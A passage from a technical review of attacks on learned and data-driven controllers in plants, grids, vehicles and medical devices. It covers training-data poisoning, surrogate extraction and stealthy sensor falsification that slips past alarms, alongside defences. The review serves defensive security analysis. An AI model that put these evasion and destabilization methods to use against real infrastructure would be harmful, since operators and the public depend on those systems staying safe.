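Without an alarm, extra channels give the attacker more directions to choose from, so knowing the weights may become more useful. With an alarm, as in the water-tank theft, knowledge is more useful when some channels still carry true readings. Erba and colleagues tested a detector, not a controller, so their figures measure how well an attacker can hide but not how much harm a learned policy would then do.

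An experiment that could decide between the two views would vary both the number of writable channels, $m$, and the alarm threshold, $\tau$. Let $D_{\text{white}}(m,\tau)$ be the most harm an attacker can do with the weights, and $D_{\text{none}}(m,\tau)$ the most harm an attacker can do without any information about the network. The value of knowing the network is then

$$V(m,\tau) = D_{\text{white}}(m,\tau) - D_{\text{none}}(m,\tau).$$

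At the Cologne junction, when the attacker can only raise the values on two channels and there is no alarm, the available figures are 17.0 and 17.5 seconds, so $V$ is about zero. When the attacker can raise or lower the values on all 16 channels, $D_{\text{white}}$ is at least 56.4 seconds, but nobody has measured $D_{\text{none}}$. There are no figures for the cases with a strict alarm.

Both attackers would need the same knowledge of the junction and the alarm, or the experiment couldn't separate the effect of knowing the network from the effect of knowing the plant. Both should be able to plan ahead. The researchers would have to test upward-only and two-way changes separately, and choose several sets of channels for each $m$, because some inputs matter more than others.

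If $V$ stayed near zero in every cell, the access view would be right for that controller. If $V$ became large with a few writable channels and a strict alarm, protecting the weights would be worthwhile at well-monitored plants, where insiders are most likely to face those conditions. $V$ would probably be small in some cells and large in others, so an operator would need to know which cell its own plant is in.

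### Falsifying the training data

When an attacker falsifies training data, the network hasn't been trained yet, so it has no finished weights to steal. The attacker may still know the plant, the method engineers will use to design the controller, and the checks they run on the data. Two results from 2026 make opposite assumptions about this knowledge. Both concern data-driven linear control, not neural networks. In this kind of control, engineers use recorded data to calculate a matrix $K$, and the controller issues the command $u = Kx$, where $x$ is the plant's state, a list of the quantities that describe its condition.

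The one that assumes less knowledge is from April. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, consider a plant that follows

$$x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k).$$

Engineers run an experiment on the system and record the states and commands. The attacker then rewrites the recorded states without knowing $A$, $B$ or how the engineers will calculate $K$.

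In the toy tank, let $x$ be the error in the water level and $u$ the change in pump speed from its normal setting. The error follows $x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1u(k)$. With $K = -5$, the error is multiplied by $1 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 0.5$ every minute, so it shrinks toward zero, as it would with any multiplier between −1 and 1.

The attacker rewrites the records so that they fit $x(k+1) = -x(k) + 0.1u(k)$. To make this false tank stable, the engineers must choose a $K$ that puts $-1 + 0.1K$ between −1 and 1. The real multiplier, $1 + 0.1K$, is always 2 higher, so it lies between 1 and 3. The level error therefore grows every minute whichever $K$ they choose, and with $K = 10$, for example, it doubles.

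In general, the attack makes the plant appear to have the matrix $A + \delta I$ in place of $A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. If $\tilde\lambda$ is an eigenvalue (a multiplier like the one above) of the apparent controlled system, the real system has the eigenvalue $\lambda = \tilde\lambda - \delta$. A successful design makes $|\tilde\lambda| < 1$, so

$$|\lambda| \ge |\delta| - |\tilde\lambda| > |\delta| - 1 .$$

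With $|\delta| \ge 2$, every $|\lambda|$ is greater than 1, so the real system is unstable. Digge and colleagues also show that a smaller shift of this kind can't guarantee instability, because some choice of $K$ would stabilize both the false plant and the real one.

The guarantee holds only if the experiment varies the inputs enough to reveal the plant's behaviour, the engineers measure the whole state, and the design method stabilizes the plant that the data describe. The attacker also needs the recorded commands and has to rewrite the states throughout the record.

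An attacker who knew the design procedure could use a smaller falsification. If the engineers always aim for a multiplier of 0.9, for example, a shift of just over 0.1 in the right direction would push the real multiplier above 1. Without knowing that target, the attacker would need a shift of 2, about twenty times as large.

A shift that large should look absurd to anyone who knows the plant. In the false records, the tank is ten centimetres too full one minute and ten too empty the next, with the pump at its normal setting. In a simulation of a chemical reactor, the falsified states also diverged far from the true ones within a few steps. Digge and colleagues call the attack hard to detect because the data still fit a linear system and the design software found a solution. That is a weak test of stealth, since the software may never compare the data with the real equipment.

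The October result, *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), assumes a much better-informed attacker, who knows the true plant model, the design method, the noise statistics and the anomaly score that the engineers use to check the data. To compute the score, the engineers take the best-fitting model among all those they consider possible and measure how badly it predicts each next state. The attacker alters the readings as they arrive, without seeing later data.

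Tsuboi and colleagues prove which alterations in a broad class leave this score unchanged for every possible dataset. Under their assumptions, the attacker must multiply every state by the same invertible matrix $T$ and add no constant. The matrix must also preserve the score's noise-weighted measure of error and turn every model the engineers consider possible into another such model.

The simplest example is $T = -I$, which reverses the sign of every state. In the toy tank, a faster pump would then appear to lower the water. An engineer who wanted a multiplier of 0.5 would choose $K = 5$ instead of the correct −5, and the real level error would grow by half every minute. The score can't reveal the reversal, because the false data fit the reversed equation exactly as well as the true data fit the real one.

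Tsuboi and colleagues tested their method on a simulated suspension system. Its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, was 0.924 with a controller designed from untampered data. The attack raised it to 2.674, while the anomaly score stayed at almost zero. Random noise of roughly similar size raised it only to 0.948, which left the system stable, and pushed the score to about 60,000. The random falsification did almost no lasting harm and was easy to detect, unlike the random queues in Cologne.

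The alarm in this experiment was permissive because it allowed any linear model. On noise-free data, the falsified trajectories of Digge and colleagues would also fit such a model perfectly and score zero, so an attacker could pass that test without any knowledge of the plant. On noisy data, their method can enlarge the errors, and the extra knowledge in the October attack becomes more valuable.

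The theorem also assumes that the engineers know nothing beforehand about how commands affect the plant. Anyone who knows that pumps fill tanks would reject the reversed data. The successful attack also made large changes. When Tsuboi and colleagues penalized them enough to cut their total size by about 60 per cent, the spectral radius fell to 0.990 and the system stayed stable.

For neural networks, the closest evidence concerns false rewards during training. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack that steers a learner towards a policy the attacker chooses. The attacker needs no prior knowledge of the learner or its environment and instead learns what it needs by exploring first. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a black-box attack on deep networks. It was about as efficient as an earlier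 white-box attack and ran about 50 times faster, but the researchers had to adapt it to the white-box attack's limits and call the comparison unfair. Both attacks require someone who can alter rewards during training. At most plants, probably fewer people can do that than can change a sensor's calibration.

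## Whether the network's structure can be kept secret

If knowing the network helps an attacker, the obvious defence is to hide it. Kashyap and colleagues at first assume that their attacker can find the architecture in the documentation and read the weights. But in their conclusion they concede that the weights of safety-critical systems such as aircraft collision avoidance are hard to get, and that a real attacker would need a method that works without them.

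An attacker may know a network's architecture without knowing its weights. The architecture can be described in a few lines of a manual, and a competent engineer could guess a workable one. The weights come from training, and owners have commercial reasons to guard them. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* that the internal control loops of devices such as solar inverters are often trade secrets.

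### Who already has the weights

Several groups normally have legitimate access to a learned controller. The developers have its weights, its training data and its reward, the score it was trained to maximize. An integrator installs it on the plant's computers. Maintenance staff back it up and reload it after a hardware fault. A supplier that retrains it remotely also needs a copy.

The insulin controller's 6,351 weights and biases take up about 25 kilobytes at four bytes each, so the file is easy to carry away. Leaked weights stay useful until somebody trains, tests and installs a new controller, which takes much longer than changing a leaked password. Restricting which staff can open the file reduces how many people could steal it, though somebody in each group will usually still need it.

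### Building a substitute

An attacker without the file can use a record of the controller's readings and commands to train a surrogate that imitates it. The record covers only the conditions the plant has been in. If the toy water tank stayed between 1.9 and 2.1 metres all year, the record has no example of how the controller responds to a level of 1.2 metres, so the surrogate's response may be different.

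Querying the controller avoids this problem, because the attacker chooses the inputs. In the heater example, where both readings are 1, the attacker can report $x_1$ as 1.01 and then as 0.99. The power comes out at 1.02 and 0.98, so the slope is $0.04/0.02 = 2$. Two more queries give a slope of −1 for $x_2$, and the attacker has the whole gradient without seeing a weight. In general,

$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

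where $L$ is what the attacker wants to increase, $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ changes only input $i$.

Chen and colleagues used this method on simulated power grids, letting the attacker change the readings by up to 5 per cent. On a grid with 39 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and users connect), the attack lowered one learned controller's average reward from −1.42 to −8.21, while random changes lowered it only to −2.22. For a conventional controller with an approximate model of the grid, the same kind of attack lowered the average reward from −1.41 to −2.44. In a separate line-switching task, the learned controller's score fell from 202 to 42 under attack and to 169 under random changes. The results varied widely between runs, and random changes seemed to improve one controller, so only the large differences mean much.

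The simulated controllers answered queries at once, and the attack took less than half a second per step. Querying a controller in service takes longer. Each gradient takes two queries per input, or 148 for the insulin controller, which acts every five minutes, so collecting them would take over twelve hours. The patient's true readings would have changed long before then. Each query would also be a false reading that could set off the alarm. Querying therefore suits an attacker with a spare unit, a test bench or a copy of the vendor's software, who is often an insider.

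### Working backwards from the reward

An attacker may also know what the controller was trained to do. Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, turned this into a method with two phases. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$ and stops where small adjustments no longer help, which means that

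$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = 0 .$$

In the first phase, before observing the target, the attacker looks for every set of weights that comes close to meeting this condition and treats each as a candidate copy. In the second phase, the attacker watches the real controller and discards any candidate whose command differs from the real one by more than a chosen error $\psi$.

The guarantee is that at least one surviving candidate $\hat\pi$ satisfies

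$$\max_s \|\hat\pi(s) - \pi(s)\| \le \psi ,$$

where $\pi$ is the real policy and $s$ ranges over all states of the plant, including those the attacker never saw. It doesn't tell the attacker which candidate that is. The attacker must know the architecture, the range of possible weights and a limit on the error in their own estimate of the reward. The proof also needs the network's output to vary smoothly with its weights, which a ReLU network doesn't do at its bends.

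For a controller that balances a pendulum, the first phase produced 2,047 candidates, five of which had weights close enough to the real ones. After 150 observations, between 1 and 13 candidates remained, and the best copy in one run had a maximum error of 0.037, within the limit of 0.04. For a car climbing out of a valley, the number of candidates fell from 9,136 to between 2 and 23. The permitted error was 0.55, which is loose if commands range from −1 to 1, as in the usual version of the task. One copy matched the car's controller throughout a recorded trip but exceeded the error limit elsewhere.

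The first phase has to sample a grid of possible parameter settings, and the pendulum's network had only 11 parameters. With two values per parameter, that grid has 2,048 settings. For the insulin controller, the number of settings would have more than 1,900 digits. The exact method is therefore no threat to a controller of ordinary size, but an attacker with the same knowledge can train a few new controllers for the same task and hope that attacks on them also work on the real one.

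### Copying a detector from its past outputs

Recent attacks need less access than either of these. In *HKD-ACPA*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) copied a detector rather than a controller. A grid's control centre uses this detector, a group of neural networks, to identify power lines that someone has cut or tampered with. The researchers copied it by distillation, which trains a surrogate on another network's outputs, including the confidence score for each answer.

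The attacker knows the layout and electrical properties of the target area, can read measurements there and at neighbouring buses, and has an archive of the detector's past outputs. The attacker can also damage lines, block the area's measurements and falsify some of those from neighbouring buses. The attack does not use the detector's weights or architecture, or involve querying it.

Ren and colleagues tested it on simulated grids with 30 and 118 buses, where the attacker could alter nine measurements by up to 25 per cent each. The table covers cases in which the detector at first found every damaged line, and gives the share in which it then missed at least one.

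| Attack | Access to the detector | 30 buses | 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | None | 24.4% | 25.3% |
| One gradient step on a surrogate | Past outputs | 66.3% | 6.9% |
| First query attack (ZOO) | Live queries | 70.5% | 41.4% |
| Second query attack (ALA) | Live queries | 69.0% | 22.1% |
| Ren and colleagues | Past outputs | 74.0% | 46.3% |

On the larger grid, the single gradient step concealed fewer lines than random changes did, though it caused many more false alarms. A surrogate therefore doesn't guarantee success, and the results depend heavily on how the attacker uses it. The new attack also lost its lead on the smaller grid when the attacker could alter 12 or 15 measurements, because both query attacks then reduced the detector's overall accuracy more.

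The comparison doesn't include an attacker who has the detector's real weights, so it can't show how much harm secrecy prevented. It does suggest that the detector's confidence values, which the surrogate learned from, would be easier to keep secret than its structure. Few people in a control room need a probability of line damage as precise as 93.27 per cent, and Ren and colleagues propose encrypting the values or making them coarser.

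### Attacks learned from normal driving

Two vehicle studies from late 2026 describe attacks that don't need a surrogate model of the controller. The November study, *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026), simulates a small electric car changing lanes at 20 kilometres an hour. The attacker can read the car's internal network and overwrite one signal, the car's reported position in the lane. The attacker learns how that signal normally behaves from recordings of ordinary driving and keeps the false values close to that pattern. The controller responds to the false values by steering the car off course.

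The car ended up 1.25 metres from its intended path (1.27 in the results table), and 0.9 metres was enough to take it out of its lane. It was outside the lane for 9.2 of the attack's 9.6 seconds. Each of the engineers' seven alarms was set to go off falsely on 1 per cent of normal samples, and none flagged more than 2.4 per cent of samples during the attack. A second attacker had the car's full design data but did no measurably better, also pushing the car 1.25 metres off course for 9.2 seconds.

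ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, gives an attack more points the more time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it needs. The attack based on design data scored 21 points, which makes its feasibility "Low", while the attack based on recordings scored only 8, which makes it "High". A manufacturer that relied on keeping its designs secret would have underestimated the danger.

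The October study used a more elaborate method on the same simulated car. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) reports a departure of 2.51 metres, and a speed error of 7.7 kilometres an hour on a test bench that ran a truck simulation in real time. According to the abstract, the attack evaded five intrusion detectors, but in the detailed results three of them flagged between 23 and 28 per cent of the samples, against a normal rate of 1 per cent. The other two flagged 0.1 per cent. A monitor that counted flags over a second or two should detect the jump in those three.

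The attacker also needed to read signals other than the false one. Without them, the largest error fell to 0.83 metres, too little to take the car out of its lane. Read access to ordinary measurements was therefore more useful to this attacker than a confidential design document, and many more people at a plant have that access.

A conventional linear controller steered the car in both lane tests, so the results are direct evidence against relying on secrecy about the plant and its alarms, but only indirect evidence about neural networks. A learned controller that steers by the same reported position would probably make the same wrong correction, but neither study tested one. Both studies also assume that driving conditions during the attack resemble those in the recordings.

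### How closely a substitute has to match

A surrogate can be a poor copy and still be a good guide for an attack. Let $w_i$ be the real controller's slope for input $i$ and $\hat w_i$ the surrogate's. An attacker who moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction the surrogate indicates achieves

$$\Delta J \approx \varepsilon \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat w_i) = (2p-1)\,\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| ,$$

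where $p$ is the share of the total slope for which the surrogate has the right sign. With $p = 0.9$ the attacker gets 80 per cent of the effect that the real weights would give. With $p = 0.5$ the attacker gets nothing, and below that the attack backfires.

The attack depends only on the signs of the surrogate's slopes, not on their sizes. For the heater, whose slopes are 2 and −1, a surrogate with slopes of 5 and −0.1 would predict the power very badly but give the same attack as the true slopes. This helps explain why, at the Cologne junction, a surrogate that predicted 79 per cent of the controller's choices did almost as much harm as one that predicted 99 per cent.

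Researchers measure how well attacks transfer by designing them on one network and testing them on another. *BadWAM* (2026) did this with robot controllers that predict future camera images as well as choosing actions. Transferred attacks were only 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points weaker than attacks designed on the target. However, the networks were similar to each other, since all were variants of one kind of model.

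Transfer varied more in *ARB4WM* (2026), which tested related agents on moving a simulated arm to a target. The average loss ranged from about 0.55 to 0.77 of the full score, depending on which agent the attacker practised on. Loss is measured from a perfect score, so it includes what the agents would have lost without an attack and somewhat overstates the harm. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) compared robot controllers that had learned from demonstrations using different methods. Attacks transferred weakly on a simple lifting task. Transferred attacks usually did more harm than random changes, and the difference was larger on harder tasks.

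Attacks designed on a substitute network can even work better than attacks designed with the target's own weights. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) examined image classifiers whose training made direct gradient attacks ineffective. False images designed on ordinary classifiers still cut the accuracy of one of them to about 8 per cent. That classifier was still vulnerable, but its own gradient didn't lead to the images that fooled it. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that image classifiers trained to resist attacks make better substitutes than ordinary ones.

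These experiments used robots and images. Attacks could transfer less well to a controller with five sensor readings and a strict alarm, because the attacker has fewer directions to try and less room for error.

### What secrecy still does

The best argument for secrecy is that it makes attacks less precise. Suppose the heater's attacker needs at least 1.5 kilowatts to cause damage, and an alarm sounds above 1.55. An attacker with the weights knows to raise $x_1$ by 0.25. An attacker without them may rely on a surrogate that gets the direction right but the slope wrong. If the surrogate's slope is 2.5 instead of 2, the attacker raises $x_1$ by 0.20, which gives only 1.4 kilowatts and does no damage. If it is 1.6, the attacker raises $x_1$ by about 0.31, which gives 1.62 kilowatts and sets off the alarm.

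An attacker without the weights can run exact search only on a surrogate, so the result is guaranteed only for the surrogate. The only sure test is to try the false readings on the plant, where a failed attempt may alert the staff. Secrecy therefore helps most at a plant with tight alarms, and little at one like the Cologne junction, where the attacker needed only to exaggerate the readings.

How much secrecy helps also depends on who the insider is. A driver with valid credentials or a thief with a shift operator's password probably has no copy of the network's weights, so secrecy makes an attack harder for them. The developer and the maintenance engineer already have the weights. A control-room operator may fall in between, without the weights but with years of recordings and a good idea of which alarms matter.

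### Changing the network over time

A defender can limit the damage from a leak by replacing the secret regularly. Security researchers call this moving target defence, and versions of it exist for image recognition, malware detection and power grids. In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) replace a single neural-network detector with a pool of them that decides by majority vote. They make each member by adding random noise to the weights of a common base network and retraining the result on different data. They renew the whole pool at intervals.

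In simulations, the pool detected up to 94.2 per cent of attacks that a single detector could miss. Detection rose above 99 per cent when the operator also changed the electrical properties of some power lines. In this combined scheme, the attacker knows the old base network and line settings but not their replacements. The result is good evidence that outdated information is less useful to an attacker. It is weaker evidence that the defence would work against an attacker who knows how the pool is built, because that attacker could build a similar pool and search for false readings that most of its members miss.

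A learned controller is harder to rotate than a detector, because the operator has to test every replacement before it runs the plant. The replacement does the same job as the old controller, so an attack designed on the old one may still work. If attacks lose only a few percentage points when moved to another network, as in *BadWAM*, rotating networks would help the defender by only about that much.

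Changing the network's weights would not help against the vehicle attacks, because they model the readings rather than the controller. Changing the electrical properties of power lines is more promising because it alters how the readings relate to one another, which makes an attacker's old recordings misleading. Some power lines already carry devices that can do this, but a water tank offers fewer ways to make such changes.

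The changes also have to be unpredictable. Xiao and Weng (2026) point out in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* that most grid schemes calculate a single plan for each operating condition. Similar days then bring similar line settings, and a patient attacker can learn the pattern. Their system generates many different plans of comparable quality for the operator to choose from. However, its security score measures how visible an attack would be if the attacker were still using the old settings, so protection against an attacker who keeps learning has to come from the variety of the plans.

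*BALLAST* (2026) measured how often machine learning could predict the pattern of a defence that reshuffles an industrial network at intervals. It succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time. After the designers randomized the timing and restricted how the shuffling could repeat, this fell to 8.3 per cent, which is still 2.7 times the rate for guessing.

An insider who stores the next set of weights or loads it onto the controller can read it before it goes into service, so rotating the weights does not keep them secret from that person. Rotation is most useful against a former employee who left with an old copy, provided that someone has also closed the account through which the employee received new copies.

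## The view that the network should be hardened

An operator who can't keep every insider away from the weights or inputs can still try to make false inputs less harmful by hardening the learned controller, which means building or training it so that a falsified reading changes its actions less.

A false reading harms the plant only through the controller's response to it. Hardening weakens that response regardless of where the reading came from, so it helps against a stolen account, a careless technician and a worn-out sensor alike. It also takes effect immediately, without waiting for an operator to notice a problem, which took weeks at Maroochy. Much of the behaviour it removes is unwanted anyway. Gradient attacks work because a network may change its action sharply between two nearly identical readings, which a good controller seldom has a reason to do.

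### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training puts a simulated attacker into the training loop:

1. The controller practises on a simulated plant until it performs reasonably well.
2. At some steps, the attacker shifts the readings by up to ε in whatever direction makes the controller's action worst.
3. The controller acts on the false readings, and the simulated plant responds from its true state.
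4. The training program adjusts the weights to improve the result, and the attacker then recalculates its changes for the new weights.

Early versions of this often failed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the problem the mathematical form that later work uses. In each true state $s$, the attacker may report any state from a permitted set $B(s)$. They proved that the attacker's damage has a limit:

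$$\max_s \left\{ V(s) - \tilde V(s) \right\} \le \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big).$$

Here $V$ is the expected total reward without an attack, and $\tilde V$ is the expected total reward under the worst attack. $D$ measures how differently the policy $\pi$ behaves in the true and the false state, from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap. The constant $\alpha$ depends on the size of the rewards and the weight given to later rewards.

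This guarantee is very weak. If each reward lies between −1 and 1 and is discounted by 1 per cent per step, $\alpha$ is 19,802, although no attack could reduce the total discounted reward by more than 200. The formula is therefore uninformative unless $D$ is below about 0.01. It was more useful in training, as a reason to penalize the controller for any large difference between its action in a state and its action in the worst permitted false state.

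Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated walking robots. With ordinary training, a one-legged hopping robot scored 3,168, but only 733 under the strongest of five attacks. After simple adversarial training, with attacks on half the steps, it scored 174 even without an attack. With one version of the penalty, it scored 3,704 without an attack and 1,224 under the strongest one, so the attack still removed two thirds of the score. The penalty helped a humanoid robot far more, raising its score from 5,271 to 6,624 without an attack and from 884 to 6,074 under attack.

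### A voltage controller trained under attack

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, March 2026) applied adversarial training to a simulated power grid, a standard test network with 123 buses and 20 solar installations. Once an hour, the learned controller reads the voltages and the batteries' charge, then sets the solar inverters, capacitors, transformer taps and batteries. Its reward falls when voltages deviate from their nominal value, when power is wasted and when devices switch too often.

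The simulated attacker falsified only the voltage readings, by up to 0.1 each. Training ran for 9,000 simulated days. The attacks began after the first 1,000 days because strong attacks at the start had made training unstable. After that, the attacker acted with a probability of one half. One controller trained against the one-step gradient rule and another against a 20-step version. The table gives results over 50 simulated days. A violation is a bus voltage more than 5 per cent from nominal at one time step.

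| Controller | Attack in the test | Average reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | −7.11 | 650 |
| Ordinary | One-step | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary | 20-step | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| Trained against one-step | None | −6.88 | not given |
| Trained against one-step | One-step | −9.43 | 0 |
| Trained against one-step | 20-step | −10.35 | 257 |
| Trained against 20-step | None | −6.73 | not given |
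| Trained against 20-step | One-step | −9.16 | 0 |
| Trained against 20-step | 20-step | −8.49 | 0 |

Hardening apparently didn't worsen normal operation, since both hardened controllers did slightly better than the ordinary one without an attack. But the ordinary controller performed poorly, allowing 650 violations without an attack, while the controller trained against the 20-step attack allowed none even under attack. Chung and Zhang call it surprising that the ordinary controller learned more slowly, and suggest that the attacks made the others explore more. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better training in general, and a well-tuned ordinary controller would have been a fairer comparison. The study also doesn't report how often the hardened controllers switched devices without an attack, so the wear on equipment in normal operation is unknown.

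The results show that a controller can learn to withstand the attacks it was trained against and a closely related one. The tests used the same limit of 0.1 as the training, so they don't show how the controller would perform at a higher limit such as 0.15, and none of the attackers planned ahead.

### Limiting how steeply the output can change

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because an attack that nobody tried in training may still work. A smoothness limit does give one. A controller $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of $L$ if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

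$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| .$$

An input change of size ε can then move the output by at most $L\varepsilon$, whatever method the attacker used to find it.

In the heater example, the power changes fastest when both neurons are on. It then equals $4x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$, whose steepest slope is $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$, so $L = 5$. If the pair of readings moves a straight-line distance of at most 0.1, the power changes by at most 0.5 kilowatts from any starting point. When both readings start at 1, only the first neuron is on, and the largest possible change is actually about 0.22 kilowatts. A single constant for the whole network has to cover its steepest region, even if the plant rarely operates there.

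Calculating $L$ exactly is impractical for large networks, so engineers use an upper bound. The simplest method finds the most each layer can amplify a change in its input, then multiplies these values together. For the heater, this gives $2.62 \times 2.24 \approx 5.85$, while the exact value is 5. The error usually grows with the number of layers, and a controller built to satisfy such a loose bound is smoother than it needs to be.

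Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, compared ways of building the limit into the network itself. They mainly tested controllers that swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. An unrestricted network scored −153, and one with a limit of 4 scored −157, which is almost as good. When an attacker who knew the pendulum's physics planned false readings over 50 steps at a time, the unrestricted controller could not keep the pendulum up, while the limited one only wobbled. The limited controller also coped with a delay of a tenth of a second in its readings. Lowering the limit to 3 made control worse even without an attack.

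The type of layer also mattered. In the video game Pong, two of the looser methods never produced a winning player with a limit of 20 or less, although a tighter method produced a good player at 10.

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) connects the Lipschitz constant to a limit on the total loss of performance, and reports the same trade-off between performance and robustness as in adversarial training. Some trade-off is unavoidable, because limiting how sharply the controller can react to false readings also limits how sharply it can react to true ones, such as a drop in pressure from a burst pipe.

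### Choosing the action with the best worst case

The third method leaves the trained network alone and changes how the controller uses it. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for networks that give each possible action a value $Q$, an estimate of the future reward. An ordinary controller picks the action with the highest value at the reported state. Theirs assumes that the true state could be anywhere within ε of the reported state $\tilde s$, and picks

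$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \min_{\|s - \tilde s\| \le \varepsilon} Q(s, a).$$

Suppose the toy tank's reported level is 2.30 metres and ε is 0.15, so the true level lies between 2.15 and 2.45. At 2.30, the network values full pump speed at 9 and half speed at 7. But if the true level is 2.45, a minute at full speed takes it to the overflow at 2.50, so full speed has a value of −50. Half speed is worth at least 6 throughout the range. The cautious controller therefore chooses half speed, where the ordinary one would choose full speed.

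Because finding the exact minimum at every step would be slow, Lütjens and colleagues compute a lower bound on it by passing lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. The calculation took about 20 milliseconds for 11 actions. Each input can have its own ε, which is essential for a controller whose inputs are in different units, such as metres, degrees and volts.

In a simulation of a robot avoiding a pedestrian, the cautious rule reduced collisions when an attacker falsified the pedestrian's position. The best ε increased with the size of the attack. But when ε was above about 0.1 metres, the robot moved away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. An operator who chooses a large ε to be safe may get a controller too cautious to do its job.

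The guarantee also depends on the network's values being right. If the network wrongly rates full speed as safe at 2.45 metres, the rule will choose it. Lütjens and colleagues suspect that such errors explain part of the running away, since a wide range includes states that rarely appeared in training.

### A home battery

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) showed the drawback of hardening more clearly, in a study of a building's energy use. The study used CityLearn, a simulator based on measurements from Californian homes. The controller charges and discharges a battery to reduce the power a house draws from the grid. With the controller, the house used 12% less electricity than without it.

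One attack changed about 99 per cent of the controller's actions but raised consumption only to 0.91, because most of the new actions were close to the old ones. Another attack steered the controller towards the worst action at each step and raised consumption to 3.27, but it shifted the temperature readings by several degrees each time, which would have been obvious.

Broda-Milian and colleagues then designed a hard-to-detect attack that changed most readings by no more than 3 per cent of their range. They tried it on controllers trained with two common learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. The table shows how much the attack raised each measure, as a share of the house's figure with no controller. "Ramping" is the change in consumption from one hour to the next.

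| Controller | Consumption | Daily peak | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 20 fixed battery settings | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.142 |
| PPO, any battery setting | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.156 |
| SAC, any battery setting | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.123 |

Restricting the controller to 20 settings cut the extra consumption by about three quarters, with almost no loss in normal operation. This result fits poorly with the smoothness approach, because a controller that jumps between fixed settings has no finite Lipschitz constant. Small false changes probably had little effect because most were too small to switch the setting. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the fixed settings, since the second controller needed 80 times as much training and a different reward. The fixed settings also gave no advantage over SAC on ramping.

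Broda-Milian and colleagues also tried a form of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues had proposed in 2021, in which the controller and a learned attacker take turns training against the latest version of each other. The resulting controller's performance fell less under every attack than that of the unhardened one. But it used so much more electricity in normal operation that it still consumed more than the unhardened one under the weaker attacks. The researchers advise against the method for this task, though they think it could make sense for a large storage plant whose failure would affect the grid.

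Their choice of ε may explain some of that loss in performance. They set it from the normal variation in each reading, which let the training attacker change most kinds of input by between 16 and 52 per cent of their range. The attack that was hard to detect changed inputs by 3 per cent. The training therefore protected the controller against falsifications that an alarm would have caught anyway, and training against changes of 3 per cent might have reduced performance much less. Nobody reports having tried that on this building.

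### Attackers who know the defence

An insider may well know how the controller has been hardened. Testing a defence against attackers who don't know this can make it look better than it is. For instance, the attacker that Lütjens and colleagues simulated assumed that the robot would follow its original policy, without the cautious rule.

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a larger comparison from June 2026, has the same problem. It tested 192 combinations of attacks and defences on a spacecraft-landing task and a motorway simulator. The defences filter the readings before the network receives them. Some did more harm than the attacks, while averaging the last three readings worked well throughout. But the software applies the attack before the filter, and the attacker takes only the network into account, not the filter. An attacker who knew about the averaging could keep the falsification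 constant, because the average of three readings that are each 0.10 metres too low is also 0.10 metres too low.

Researchers now usually test hardened policies more strictly. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used three kinds of learned attack and trained the attackers separately against each hardened controller. It reports results for the controller that did best under attack, so an operator who trains only one should expect it to do worse.

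Training an attacker for each defence may still not be enough. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 versions of one learned attack, which differed only in their settings. The settings that did the most damage to one defence often failed against another. A study that tunes its attacker on one controller and reuses those settings on the rest will therefore make some of them look more robust than they are. The voltage study used two gradient attacks and no learned attacker, which falls well short of tuning a learned attacker against each controller.

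### An insider need not stay within ε

All these methods protect only against changes of up to ε, but an insider who writes values directly can make larger ones. Zhang and colleagues restricted the attacker to $B(s)$ partly because without a restriction "the problem can become trivial".

This is because a useful controller takes different actions in different situations, and someone who can report any situation can get any of those actions. If engineers halved all the slopes of the heater's network, an attacker who wanted half a kilowatt more would raise $x_1$ by 0.5 instead of 0.25. A controller would be immune only if it ignored its readings, which would make it useless.

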